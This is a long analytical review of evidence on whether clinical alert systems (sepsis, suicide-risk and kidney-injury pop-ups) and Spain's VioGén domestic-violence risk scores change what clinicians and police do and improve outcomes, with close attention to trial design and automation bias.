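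A second study of TREWS looked at deaths among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics, out of 590,736 patients it had monitored, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Mirugwe calls this a trial, but it was not randomised, and the comparison has the same weakness as the one for antibiotics. In the first study, clinicians were also more likely to dismiss alerts for the most severely ill patients. Those patients are more likely to die anyway, so the dismissed group would have had more deaths even if the alert had no effect. Johns Hopkins and two of the researchers are entitled to revenue from the company that licenses the technology.

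A Korean study of cardiac arrest alerts has the same problem in a more serious form. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* compared 1,409 patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours of an alert with 1,497 whom they did not. Cardiac arrests were about half as common in the first group (1.06% against 2.07%, or about 15 arrests against 31). But a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before staff responded, would presumably count in the second group, and that alone could produce much of the difference.

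### Trials that hid the alert

A randomised trial can avoid these problems by hiding the alert from some staff while the software still records it. Researchers can then compare all the patients whose alerts were shown with all those whose alerts were hidden, whatever the staff did next.

*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* reports the largest such trial discussed here, on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals from 2019 to 2021. The alerts were hidden on every ward at first, then revealed to five more wards every two months, in random order. They used a very simple score that checks for three danger signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. Two of these signs triggered an alert to the patient's nurse and doctor, who had been trained to respond and were expected to acknowledge it, according to NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors.

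Among roughly 60,000 patients, deaths in hospital within 90 days were 15% lower when staff could see the alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). After a visible alert, staff were 30% more likely to order a blood test for lactate, a sign that organs are short of oxygen, and more than twice as likely to order intravenous fluids. These responses make it more plausible that the alerts reduced deaths. However, emergency resuscitation calls and new dialysis treatment increased, so the extra attention may have had drawbacks. Every ward moved from hidden to visible alerts, so the researchers had to use statistical adjustment to separate the effect of the alerts from that of the date. The Covid-19 pandemic also began partway through the study.

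Other trials have been less encouraging. Scott and colleagues randomised when sites began to see alerts for septic shock, the most dangerous stage of sepsis. In one group, 39.0% of patients received the early treatment being measured, compared with 38.9% in the other. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review that describes the trial, also reports no material effect on shock or time to antibiotics. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that an alert in a Thai hospital raised the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median time to antibiotics fell by only four minutes, from 50 to 46.

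Model accuracy doesn't explain these results. The Saudi score was far cruder than the machine-learning models in the other two trials, yet only it has good evidence of fewer deaths. The reason may be that alerts help most where staff would otherwise be slow to notice sepsis. Thai emergency staff already gave most patients antibiotics within an hour, so the alert could save them little time. There is more room for improvement on hospital wards, where a nurse may see a patient only every few hours. No trial has tested this explanation directly, and the hospitals differed in many other ways.

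Pooled results look better than those from the trials that found little or no effect. Kshatri (2026), in *From AUC to Action*, cites a meta-analysis of 22 emergency department studies in which sepsis alerts were associated with 19% lower mortality. That association is only as reliable as the comparisons behind it, and the TREWS studies show how easily such comparisons can overstate an alert's benefit.

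Better evidence may be coming for cardiac arrest alerts. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned randomised trial that will introduce the alert in stages at several Korean hospitals. Some of the researchers work for VUNO, a medical AI company.

### Alert fatigue or good judgement

Poly and colleagues found high override rates for drug alerts, but those rates can't show whether the doctors were worn out or the alerts were useless. In 2017, Ancker and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by using the records of 112 primary care clinicians to examine what made acceptance fall. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in a visit, and 10% less likely with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for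 the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no detectable difference. If clinicians were becoming desensitised, acceptance of newly introduced reminders should also have declined over time, but it didn't.

So the problem seems to have been the number of alerts competing for clinicians' attention, not how hard they were working or how long they had used the system. But we would also expect the finding about repeats if clinicians were paying full attention. If a patient refused a flu vaccine in October, a second reminder in November gives the clinician no new information, and it is reasonable to dismiss it.

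The TREWS data separate fatigue from judgement a little better because they record both whether clinicians evaluated an alert and whether they believed it. Clinicians were less likely to evaluate an alert promptly if their unit had received many in the previous 24 hours. They can't have been judging the patient in those cases, so this looks like overload. They were about 22% more likely to evaluate an alert if they had recently dealt with another. This is again the opposite of desensitisation, although it may just mean that some clinicians like the tool more than others.

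Clinicians dismissed some of the alerts they evaluated because symptoms were missing, which is a sensible reason for doubt even if the patient later turns out to have sepsis. They also dismissed more alerts in the evening and overnight, even after the researchers allowed for differences between patients, though the time of day is not a sensible reason to doubt an alert. Among patients with sepsis who went on to need a substantial course of antibiotics, clinicians dismissed 712 (29%) of the 2,463 alerts they evaluated promptly. Some of those dismissals may have been correct at the time, since clinicians were judging whether the patient had sepsis at that moment.

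Alerts also become less useful as staff gain training and experience, and in units with more senior staff for each patient, according to 22 nurses and senior doctors in three English hospital groups. Lazzarino, Borek and colleagues interviewed them for *Views and Uses of Sepsis Digital Alerts in National Health Service Trusts*. Junior staff said an alert gave them the confidence to investigate and call for help. A low response rate might therefore be harmless among senior doctors in intensive care but would be worrying among new nurses on a night shift, and a hospital-wide average would hide the difference.

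Wong and colleagues recommend muting repeat alerts from the second Epic model. They found that muting them for eight hours after the first alert greatly reduced the total but did not improve accuracy. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same eight-hour muting, the model's accuracy fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which is barely better than guessing. Patients who later develop sepsis often trigger an alert too early, and further alerts are then muted during the hours when they would be most useful.

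How much muting matters depends on what staff do with the first alert. The Boston simulation does not count the benefit of a nurse seeing an early alert and watching the patient more closely for the rest of the shift. Muting does little harm if staff respond this way, but if they dismiss the alert and forget it, they lose the second chance a later alert would have given them. A hospital could perhaps avoid the problem by allowing a new alert during the muted period if the patient's score rises sharply, although neither study tested this.

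### Who gets the alert

Hospitals can also protect busy staff by having someone else read the alerts first. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, does this with its Advance Alert Monitor, which flags patients outside intensive care who are likely to deteriorate. Specially assigned nurses working remotely receive the alerts, review the patients' records and, if concerned, contact the hospital's rapid-response team. Ward staff therefore hear from a colleague who has already looked at the case, and they never see most of the false alerts.

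*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020) evaluated the programme as Kaiser introduced it in stages at 19 hospitals. The researchers compared patients who reached the alert threshold at hospitals already using the programme with those who reached it at hospitals still waiting for it. After adjustment, mortality within 30 days of the alert was 16% lower with the programme (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%).

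This is stronger evidence than the TREWS studies provide, because it counts every patient who reached the threshold, including those whose alerts the nurses set aside. A doctor's prior suspicion can't determine which group a patient is in. The evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would provide, since Kaiser didn't randomise the order of the hospitals and care may have been improving anyway. The result also reflects the combined effect of the model, remote nurses and rapid-response teams. Nobody has tested the same model with alerts sent straight to the ward, so how much of the benefit comes from the nurses is unknown.

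An alert system can fail even when remote nurses screen its alerts. Campbell, George and Guha, in *Practitioner Attitudes towards an Early Warning System*, studied an American hospital where nurses in a remote unit decided whether to call the ward about alerts from the Rothman Index, a commercial deterioration score. The remote nurses doubted that the index could do better than colleagues at the bedside. For instance, it sent alerts about patients who hadn't eaten for 12 hours because they were waiting for surgery. But the remote nurses also found that the alerts gave them a reason to call, and that newer ward nurses came to rely on them as mentors through these calls. The administrators, who weren't part of the calls, saw the system as a drain on resources, and the hospital ended the contract.

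When sepsis alerts go straight to the ward, a nurse's response can affect a doctor's. The nurse is often the first to see the alert and the patient, but usually only a doctor can order the antibiotics. *It Takes Two to Make It Right* links nurses' responses to sepsis alerts with how well doctors then follow the treatment protocol. A doctor's low response rate may therefore be partly due to a nurse being too busy to pass on a concern.

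Two further studies suggest that involving a second person helps. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, in which the hospital showed an alert in the patient's record and notified a pharmacist at the same time. The median time from arrival to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, up from 22.5. The trial can't separate the pharmacist's effect from the alert's.

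Gallo and colleagues studied an alert that requires a nurse and a doctor to meet briefly about the patient. They compared patients just above and just below the alert threshold. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* reports that patients just above it were 10.4 percentage points less likely to need an escalation in care. The same kind of comparison found no clear effect for Wisconsin's dropout labels, which didn't require anyone to act.

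The best test so far of where to send sepsis alerts is a pair of trials that randomised whether the nurse, the prescribing clinician, both or neither received them. Veeva's clinical trial listing *sepsis electronic prompting for timely intervention and care for emergency department patients* gives an enrolment of 25,668. Its listing for the companion trial on the wards, *sepsis electronic prompting for timely intervention and care for inpatients*, gives another 12,284. Both trials are complete, but their results do not appear to be public yet. Because all four groups have the same model and hospitals, the results should show how much the choice of recipient matters on its own.

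## Pop-up warnings for suicide risk and kidney injury

Hospitals must also decide how an alert appears on the screen. A pop-up interrupts a clinician's work, while a passive alert, like the TREWS icon, stays in the record for somebody to notice. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee compared the two in a randomised trial, using a model that predicts suicide attempts. Clinicians responded far more often to the pop-up, but the trial was too small to show whether it made patients safer. Larger trials of kidney injury alerts, led from Yale University, measured patient outcomes and found no clear benefit.

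### A pop-up against a note in the record

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) describes the Vanderbilt trial, which took place in neurology clinics. Some neurological illnesses, such as Huntington's disease, raise the risk of suicide, but not all of these clinics routinely asked patients about it. When a patient checked in, the model used diagnoses, medicines, past visits and demographic details to estimate the chance of a suicide attempt within 30 days. An estimate of 2% or more raised a flag.

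Over six months from August 2022, the model scored 7,732 visits and flagged 596 of them (8%). The records software randomly assigned each flag to one of two displays. In 289 visits, the clinician got a pop-up. In the other 307, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in a side panel, and the clinician had to hover over them to see the full message. Either way, the clinician could choose to screen the patient, with a standard questionnaire or in their own words. The researchers later read the notes to see whether anyone had recorded an assessment. They also searched the notes of patients at similar risk from the previous year, when there was no alert.

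| | Pop-up | Passive note | Previous year, no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 | 832 |
| Clinician chose to screen | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) | – |
| Notes record an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) | 64 (8%) |

Clinicians were about 11 times as likely to choose screening when they got the pop-up. (The paper describes an "18-fold" higher rate, but 18 is the odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference here.)

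In 58 of the 121 visits where a clinician answered the pop-up by choosing to screen, the notes contain no assessment. Some of these clinicians probably asked, heard that the patient had no suicidal thoughts, and didn't write it down. Others may have meant to ask and run out of time, or agreed to screen only to close the pop-up, although they could have dismissed it. The trial data can't show how often each of these happened. Clinicians could type comments into the alert, and most of the 40 who did mentioned whether they had screened the patient or that the result was negative. But these comments cover only 7% of the visits, and clinicians who had screened the patient were probably more likely to leave one.

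With the passive note, 11 of the 12 clinicians who chose to screen recorded an assessment. They had opened the note and clicked, so they were presumably already inclined to ask. The pop-up also reached clinicians who were less inclined, so a smaller share recorded an assessment, but many more patients had one on record. Every five to six pop-ups produced one more recorded assessment than the passive note would have.

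The 4% rate with passive notes is oddly low, half that of the previous year. One possible reason is automation bias. The same clinician could get pop-ups for some patients and passive notes for others, and might have started to find the lack of a pop-up reassuring.

A difference in counting seems more likely. Every assessment in the trial figures comes from a visit where the clinician had first chosen to screen through the alert, while the previous year's figure comes from a search of all the notes. At the previous year's rate, about 23 of the other 295 visits with a passive note would have had an assessment, but the published figures include none. Clinicians probably did not all stop asking, and Walsh and colleagues acknowledge that some may have assessed patients without using the alert. So although the 4% is good evidence that clinicians ignored the note, it does little to show that the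 note made them less careful.

Pop-ups have also done better than passive alerts in studies that Walsh and colleagues cite on heart failure drugs, the isolation of infectious patients and depression questionnaires. Clinicians still prefer passive alerts, though they admit they might miss them, and frequent pop-ups can cause alert fatigue. Preferences may depend on the danger, since the pediatric clinicians in *Exploring the Perspectives of Pediatric Health Care Providers, Youth Patients, and Caregivers* wanted suicide alerts to grab their attention.

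Passive alerts can work, as the high response to the TREWS icon shows. Hospital staff expect to deal with sepsis and know it's urgent, whereas a neurologist seeing someone about a tremor may not think of suicide risk as part of the visit.

### Too few attempts to count

None of the patients in the Vanderbilt trial had a recorded suicide attempt in the 30 days after the visit, whichever alert their clinician saw. This is almost no evidence about whether the alerts work, because so few attempts were expected. *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* (Walsh, Johnson and colleagues, 2021), an earlier test at the same medical centre, found that about one in 225 predictions above the 2% threshold preceded a recorded attempt within 30 days. At that rate, two or three attempts would follow the 596 flagged visits, too few to distinguish an effect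 of the pop-up from chance even if it had prevented every attempt in its group.

A trial would need about 21,000 flagged visits to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% drop in suicide attempts, and these clinics would take about 18 years to reach that number. The trial may need even more visits, because the earlier test covered hospital stays, emergency visits and day surgery, whose patients may be at greater risk than people visiting a neurologist.

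The model's percentages are also far too high for clinicians to read as real probabilities. Flagged patients in the trial had an average score of just over 3%, which would mean about 19 suicide attempts among the 561 patients. The scores can still be useful for ranking patients.

The 2021 paper defends such a low share of correct flags by comparing the model with screening for abnormal blood fats. In the highest-risk group, the model flagged 271 people for each suicide attempt it correctly predicted, while doctors once had to screen 418 people to prevent one cardiac death. This comparison makes the model look better than it should, because the attempts it predicted might not have been preventable.

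The clinics could also have asked everyone, which would have reached patients at risk whom the model missed. The 2021 paper assumes that asking takes a minute, so asking at all 7,732 visits would have taken about 129 hours, or less than two hours for each of the 71 clinicians over six months. Asking probably takes longer than that, and patients who say yes need much more time. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* describes a similar debate about treatment. England's health guidance body advises against using prediction models for people who have already harmed themselves, and some experts would offer therapy to all of them instead. The review notes that the English advice rests on only two studies.

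A larger Vanderbilt trial may not happen soon. Veeva's *Clinical Decision Support to Prevent Suicide*, a copy of the trial's registration, mentions a second phase in other specialties but lists only the 596 participants in the neurology phase. Walsh (2025), in the September talk *From Publication to Pragmatic Trial*, presented a trial on blood clots as the team's next one. Another group's *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* describes a trial of a suicide risk model among mental health patients in three large health systems. That trial could be more informative, because suicide attempts are more common among these patients and their clinicians are better placed to help.

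### An accurate alert that didn't help

Acute kidney injury is a sudden drop in the kidneys' ability to filter blood. It affects about 15% of hospital patients and usually has no symptoms. Doctors record it in fewer than half of cases. The alerts in the Yale trials appear when a blood test shows that creatinine, a waste product the kidneys remove, has risen by a set amount. Because the alerts are based on this measured rise rather than a prediction, they are almost always right, so false alarms can't explain a failure to help patients.

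Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, enrolled 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. Only 11 of them didn't have acute kidney injury, and they were included because of laboratory errors. For about half of the patients, a pop-up appeared to every doctor or other prescriber who opened the record, and kept appearing until that person agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis. The pop-up linked to a menu of tests but didn't recommend any treatment. For the other patients, the software logged the alert without showing it.

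The pop-up changed what staff recorded more than how they treated patients. They listed kidney injury among the patient's problems in 70% of cases with the pop-up and 63% without it. They ordered intravenous fluids for 38% of patients with the pop-up and 35% without it, and urine tests for 17% and 15%. They consulted a kidney specialist equally often in both groups. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the pop-up group had worsening kidney injury, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% of the others (relative risk 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13). The death rate was 8.9% in both groups.

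### More deaths at two hospitals

The death rates with and without the pop-up were equal overall, but the results differed worryingly between hospitals. At the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 765 of the patients, 15.6% of patients died when staff saw the pop-up (59 deaths), compared with 8.6% when they didn't (33 deaths). At the four teaching hospitals, the death rate was 11% lower with the pop-up, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

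Wilson and colleagues found no cause for the deaths. Extra fluids can overload a patient whose kidneys are failing, but differences in fluids didn't account for the deaths. Differences in medicines, specialist consultations, which staff received the pop-up and how many other alerts they got didn't account for them either. The researchers suggest that the pop-ups may have distracted staff from more important care, or led them to do something unnecessary for fear of being sued. Teaching hospitals may also have better safeguards against mistakes such as wrong drug doses.

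There are reasons to take the deaths seriously. A gap this large would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.003). The 8.6% death rate without the pop-up also matches the rate at the same hospitals two years before the trial, so the comparison group's death rate wasn't unusually low. The researchers had also planned the comparison between hospitals before alerts began at the ones where the harm later appeared.

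But that planned comparison, across all six hospitals, gave only borderline evidence of any difference (p = 0.05). The researchers grouped the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching after seeing the results, so the p-value of 0.003 overstates the strength of the evidence. The patients in the pop-up group at the non-teaching hospitals also seem to have been somewhat sicker already, since adjusting for such differences reduced the relative risk of death from 1.82 to 1.58. With no overall difference in deaths, any excess at some hospitals had to be offset by fewer deaths at others. Compared with the death rates without the pop-up, there were about 27 extra deaths at the non-teaching hospitals and about 27 fewer at the teaching hospitals.

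Another reason for doubt is that the pop-up changed what staff did for only a few patients in every hundred across the six hospitals, so it is hard to see how it could have killed seven in every hundred at two of them. It could have done harm by distracting staff, which would not show up in the orders, but there is no direct evidence of this. Chance probably explains much of the gap. The researchers call the finding a hypothesis but also write that the assumption of minimal risk "proved incorrect", which is too strong.

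Another trial at the non-teaching hospitals could have settled whether the alerts caused harm there. The Yale group asked to include them in its next trial, but the ethics board refused, even though an early check at the teaching hospitals had found no sign of harm. The refusal protected patients from a possible danger in the trial, but left that danger untested while many American hospitals and Britain's National Health Service were using kidney alerts in routine care.

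### Telling doctors what to do

The 2021 alert identified a problem but offered no solution, which was its obvious weakness. The next trial, *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023), tested a pop-up that listed drugs the patient was taking that might harm the kidneys and linked to the page for stopping them. Among the 5,060 patients in the trial, staff stopped at least one of the drugs within a day for 61% of those with the pop-up and 56% of those without it. Fewer patients in the pop-up group had bad outcomes, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

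The results for each type of drug help explain why the benefit was so small. International guidelines recommend stopping anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, but doctors were already doing so for 79% of patients, and the pop-up raised this only to 82%. The pop-up raised the rate more for a group of blood pressure drugs, from 62% to 71%. But experts disagree about whether stopping those drugs helps, and patients did no better.

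Patients taking acid-reducing drugs did seem to benefit. In that group, 27% had a bad outcome with the pop-up and 31% without it (p = 0.02). But the pop-up led staff to stop the drug for only five more patients in every hundred. If those five were at average risk, preventing every bad outcome among them would have lowered the rate by about 1.5 points, and the observed difference was 4 points. Either the pop-up also helped these patients in some other way, or the result is partly luck.

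The group then replaced the automatic message with advice from people. Aklilu, Menez and colleagues report a trial of 4,003 patients that ended in 2024 in *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*. A doctor and a pharmacist wrote recommendations for each patient within an hour of the alert, before the researchers randomised whether the patient's own clinicians would see them. Clinicians carried out 34% of the recommendations they saw, and 24% of those they didn't see were carried out anyway. With between three and four recommendations per patient, the advice led to only about one extra action for every three patients, and outcomes were no better.

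Three Yale-led trials changed care by 5 to 10 percentage points without clearly helping patients. Larger changes in care sometimes help. *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients* (Churpek, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) describes BigpAK-2, an international trial that used a urine test to identify 1,180 surgical patients at risk and gave half of them a package of recommended kidney care.

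| Intervention | Action measured | Done with it | Done without it | Did badly with it | Did badly without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pop-up, 2021 | Listing the diagnosis | 70% | 63% | 21.3% | 20.9% |
| Drug pop-up, 2023 | Stopping a drug | 61% | 56% | 23.1% | 25.3% |
| Personal advice, 2024 | Following each recommendation | 34% | 24% | 19.8% | 18.4% |
| BigpAK-2 care package | Following the package | 47% | 5% | 14.4% | 22.3% |

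In the three Yale-led trials, doing badly means worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death. In BigpAK-2, it means moderate or severe kidney injury. The patients also differed, since those in BigpAK-2 didn't yet have kidney injury. Because of these differences, the table can't prove that the larger change in care caused the difference in results.

Acting before the injury isn't enough on its own. In Chicago, Churpek and colleagues used a machine-learning score to send a kidney specialist to patients who were at risk but seemed to have no injury yet. Clinicians fully followed only 41% of the specialists' recommendations on drugs and fluids, compared with 68% when a specialist came in the usual way. The early visits didn't protect the kidneys, though with only 180 patients, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. The researchers suggest that clinicians may treat early advice as less urgent,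 or that the advice may not work at that stage.

Patients don't always do better when staff do more, either. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, combined an alert with a care package for 2,208 patients in Nanjing. Staff diagnosed and treated kidney injury more often, but patients' outcomes did not improve. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies and found no fewer deaths with alerts. Kidney injury was less likely to get worse with alerts, but more patients had dialysis.

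The Vanderbilt pop-up raised the rate of recorded assessments by 18 percentage points compared with the passive note, a larger effect on care than any of the Yale-led trials found. But asking about suicide protects patients only if the clinic can help those who say yes, and some plausible kinds of help don't work. NIH Collaboratory's *UH3 Project* reports a trial in which researchers offered extra support to outpatients with suicidal thoughts. Offering care management didn't reduce self-harm, and patients offered training in skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for people with intense emotions, harmed themselves more often than those who got usual care.

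## Domestic violence risk scores used by Spanish police

Spanish police get a risk level for every woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner, whereas the hospital alerts appear only for patients whom the software picks out. Most of these women are rated low risk, so police give them less protection and check on them less often. Spain's Interior Ministry launched the software, VioGén, in 2007. By January 2025 it had produced more than seven million assessments of over 830,000 women, according to Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which contains the current rules for police. Catalonia and the Basque Country have their own systems.

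### From the interview to a level of protection

A police officer interviews the woman and then answers about 35 questions on a form. The questions include whether the man used a weapon, whether his threats have escalated in the last six months, and whether she has told him she wants to leave. The officer should also check her account against other sources, such as witnesses, relatives and documents.

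The software adds up the answers, giving more weight to those that research has linked to repeat violence. The psychologist in charge of VioGén declined to disclose the exact formula, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020). Since 2019, a second calculation has estimated the risk of a killing and can automatically raise the overall risk level.

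Each level comes with compulsory protection and a deadline for the next assessment. The table shows the 2025 rules and the number of active cases at the end of 2024, from *Mujeres víctimas de violencia en la pareja o expareja con atención policial* by the Observatorio Estatal de Violencia sobre la Mujer.

| Level | Active cases, end of 2024 | Main protection under the 2025 rules | Next assessment due within |
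|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 43,595 | Level abolished | – |
| Low | 43,895 | Advice, emergency numbers, contact by phone or in person | 60 days with court measures, 90 without |
| Medium | 13,611 | Occasional checks at home, at work and at the children's schools | 30 days |
| High | 849 | Frequent checks on the man's movements, request for an electronic tag | 7 days |
| Extreme | 12 | Permanent police protection | 72 hours |

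Police first reassess women at medium risk or above once a court has ruled on protective measures, and at most 15 days after the original assessment. The deadlines in the table apply to later reassessments. Police must fill in the full form again after a new complaint or a breach of a court order.

Officers may raise the level if they see signs of danger that the form doesn't cover, but they may not lower it. The rule makes sense because a woman could be killed if her rating is too low, which is worse than police spending extra time on a case rated too high. But police time is scarce, and a police union says that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 women.

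### What the 95% figure shows

Officers keep the risk level assigned by the software in about 95% of cases. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a group that examines the social effects of algorithms, traces the figure to a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona. Officials gave reporters about the same figure for a 2024 New York Times investigation, republished in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*. The 2014 study predates several revisions of the form, so the rate may have changed.

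*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) describes officers' trust in the score as automation bias. The 95% acceptance rate alone doesn't prove that officers accept the score unchecked. If officers would choose the same risk level for 95 of every 100 women without seeing the score, they would keep 95% of the scores without deferring to the software. But the rate would also be 95% if they would have chosen a higher level for 30 of those 100 women and raised it for only five, leaving 25 with less protection than the officers' own judgement called for.

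The rules on changing levels also raise the acceptance rate. Officers cannot lower a level they think is too high, so it counts as accepted. Under the 2025 rules, they can also redo the form until they send the case to court, which they must do within 72 hours. An officer who doubts a low level might therefore ask more questions and correct the answers, and the final record would show no override.

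The score's only moderate accuracy is still some reason to suspect that officers defer to it. *Protocol for the police gender violence risk assessment (VPR4.0)* (2019) followed 7,147 new complaints for 320 days, and police recorded further violence in 14.3% of them. The score had a sensitivity of 79%, a specificity of 35% and an accuracy of 0.62, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. About 17% of the women above the cut-off suffered further violence, compared with 9% of those below it. An officer who has spent hours with a woman would probably have good reason to disagree with such a score more than once in 20 cases. These figures somewhat understate the score's accuracy, however, since police give more protection to women at higher risk levels and presumably prevent some attacks on them.

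Better data could show whether officers defer to the software or simply agree with it. Officers could record their own rating before seeing the software's, as Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher on AI and human decisions, recommends. If they then dropped their own higher ratings whenever the software's was lower, they would be deferring to it. Researchers could also check whether officers notice incorrect scores. Researchers did this in Allegheny County after the fault there, and found that staff often investigated families whose scores were too low. Experts could also review the case files without seeing the scores, to show how often they would have raised a level that the officer kept.

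### Violence against women rated at the lowest levels

About 8% of the women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk later reported further harm, according to ministry figures in the investigation that The Star republished. The true rates are probably higher, because some women don't go back to the police. If these rates held for all the cases active at the end of 2024, about 9,600 women at the two lowest levels would report further harm, which is 11 times the total number of women rated high or extreme.

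The investigation also used reports from a judicial agency, published between 2010 and 2022, that gave the risk levels of 98 women whose partners or former partners later killed them. Of these women, 55 had been rated as at negligible or low risk. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) gives the figure as 55 out of 247, but 247 is the number of all women killed after an assessment since 2007. The ministry declined to release the risk levels for all 247.

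The score seems to distinguish levels of risk, even though 55 of the 98 killings were of women rated at the two lowest levels. Those levels held 85% to 96% of active cases between 2010 and 2022. The other 4% to 15% of cases accounted for 44% of the killings, which suggests that women rated medium or above were several times as likely to be killed as those rated lower.

The size of that difference is uncertain, because the official counts cover a single day each year and women may spend only a short time at the top levels. Spain had only 12 cases at extreme risk on 31 December 2024, but police in Málaga see nine or ten such ratings a month, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*. The counts therefore miss many women who were at a high level earlier in the year, which makes killings at those levels look more common than they were.

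The figure of 55 also leaves out the killings that protection prevented. Some women rated high or extreme are probably alive because police were watching their abusers, so the score may be better at identifying danger than it appears from the deaths alone. No one can tell how many of the 55 women would have lived if police had rated them higher.

### A low rating as a reason not to act

In September 2016 Stefany González Escarraman, a 26-year-old mother of two living near Seville, told the Civil Guard, a national police force, that her husband had punched and choked her. The police report rated her risk as negligible. The next day a judge refused her a restraining order, citing the rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later.

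The rating also affected what the police did next. Magro Servet (2021), a Supreme Court judge, explains in *La responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por defectuoso control de la valoración* that under the rules at the time, police did not have to schedule another assessment for a woman rated negligible who had no court order, and could mark her case inactive. The low rating therefore removed the routine check that might have corrected it.

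New signs of danger appeared in those weeks. Staff at a municipal equality office were interviewing Escarraman when her husband walked in, and they recorded that she trembled and could hardly speak. The office and the Civil Guard were in contact six days before her death, but the police didn't raise her risk level.

In 2020 a national court ordered the Interior Ministry to pay her parents and children a total of €180,000. The court accepted that more protection can't always prevent a killing, but found that the police had failed to recognise a foreseeable risk.

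Accounts differ on whether the software or the officers made the first mistake. The New York Times investigation attributes the negligible rating to VioGén, while del Pozo Pérez (2023) writes that the algorithm rated the risk as low and the officers recorded it as negligible without further inquiries. If del Pozo Pérez is right, the officers didn't defer to the software, and they broke the rule against lowering a level, which already applied in 2016. Either way, the judge received a report that put her in the least urgent category.

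Judges don't have to follow the rating. María del Carmen Gutiérrez, who sits in Málaga's gender violence court, told the BBC that she sometimes grants restraining orders to women rated negligible or low. But a low rating can discourage people from asking for help. Jesús Melguizo, whose sister-in-law was killed by her husband in 2022, says he asked her lawyer for help when the husband ignored a restraining order, and was told that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score".

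### The 2025 overhaul

The government announced an overhaul, VioGén 2, in January 2025. Police had been using the new software since October 2024, and the new rules took effect on 1 July 2025, according to *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática, 2025).

The most visible change is that the ministry dropped the negligible risk level. It acknowledges in its rules that the label didn't fit cases in which women later suffered serious attacks. Police must also enter more information about each woman, which officials expect to make the predictions more accurate, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). Officers have to tell each woman her risk level and the main reasons for it, and agree on a personal safety plan with her. They can still override the assigned level only to raise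 it.

Removing the word "negligible" should make false reassurance a little less likely, but it may not change much else. Women at low risk get the same advice and help as any citizen, plus contact with the police. By 2024, police were already reviewing negligible cases every three months. If women's scores stayed the same, about 86% of the cases active at the end of 2024 would now be labelled "low", and a busy officer or judge could still take that to mean nothing needs doing.

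Those counts come from before the new rules, so they can't show whether the overhaul helped. The change of labels could also make later figures look better than they are. The two lowest groups had repeat-harm rates of 8% and 14%, and combining them gives a rate of about 11%. The reported rate among women rated low would therefore fall from 14% to 11% even if no woman were any safer.

### The ministry's defence and access to the data

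The ministry calls it an "incontestable fact" that VioGén has helped reduce violence against women. By its figures, repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007, and only about 0.03% of the women assessed have been killed. The ministry argues that killings are too rare to predict accurately. It also objects to judging VioGén by the risk levels of women who were later killed, because some were killed more than a year after their first assessment or by a different partner.

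The points about the killings are fair, but the fall in repeat attacks is weak evidence for VioGén. Courts, policing and women's willingness to report violence may also have changed since 2007, and there is no comparison group without the system. Comparing women who had protection with women who didn't would also mislead, because judges tend to impose protection orders on more dangerous offenders. *'As Time Goes By'*, a study of more than 6,000 people sentenced for partner violence, at first found more reoffending among those under protection orders. The difference was no longer significant once the analysis allowed for judges' tendency and excluded breaches of the orders themselves.

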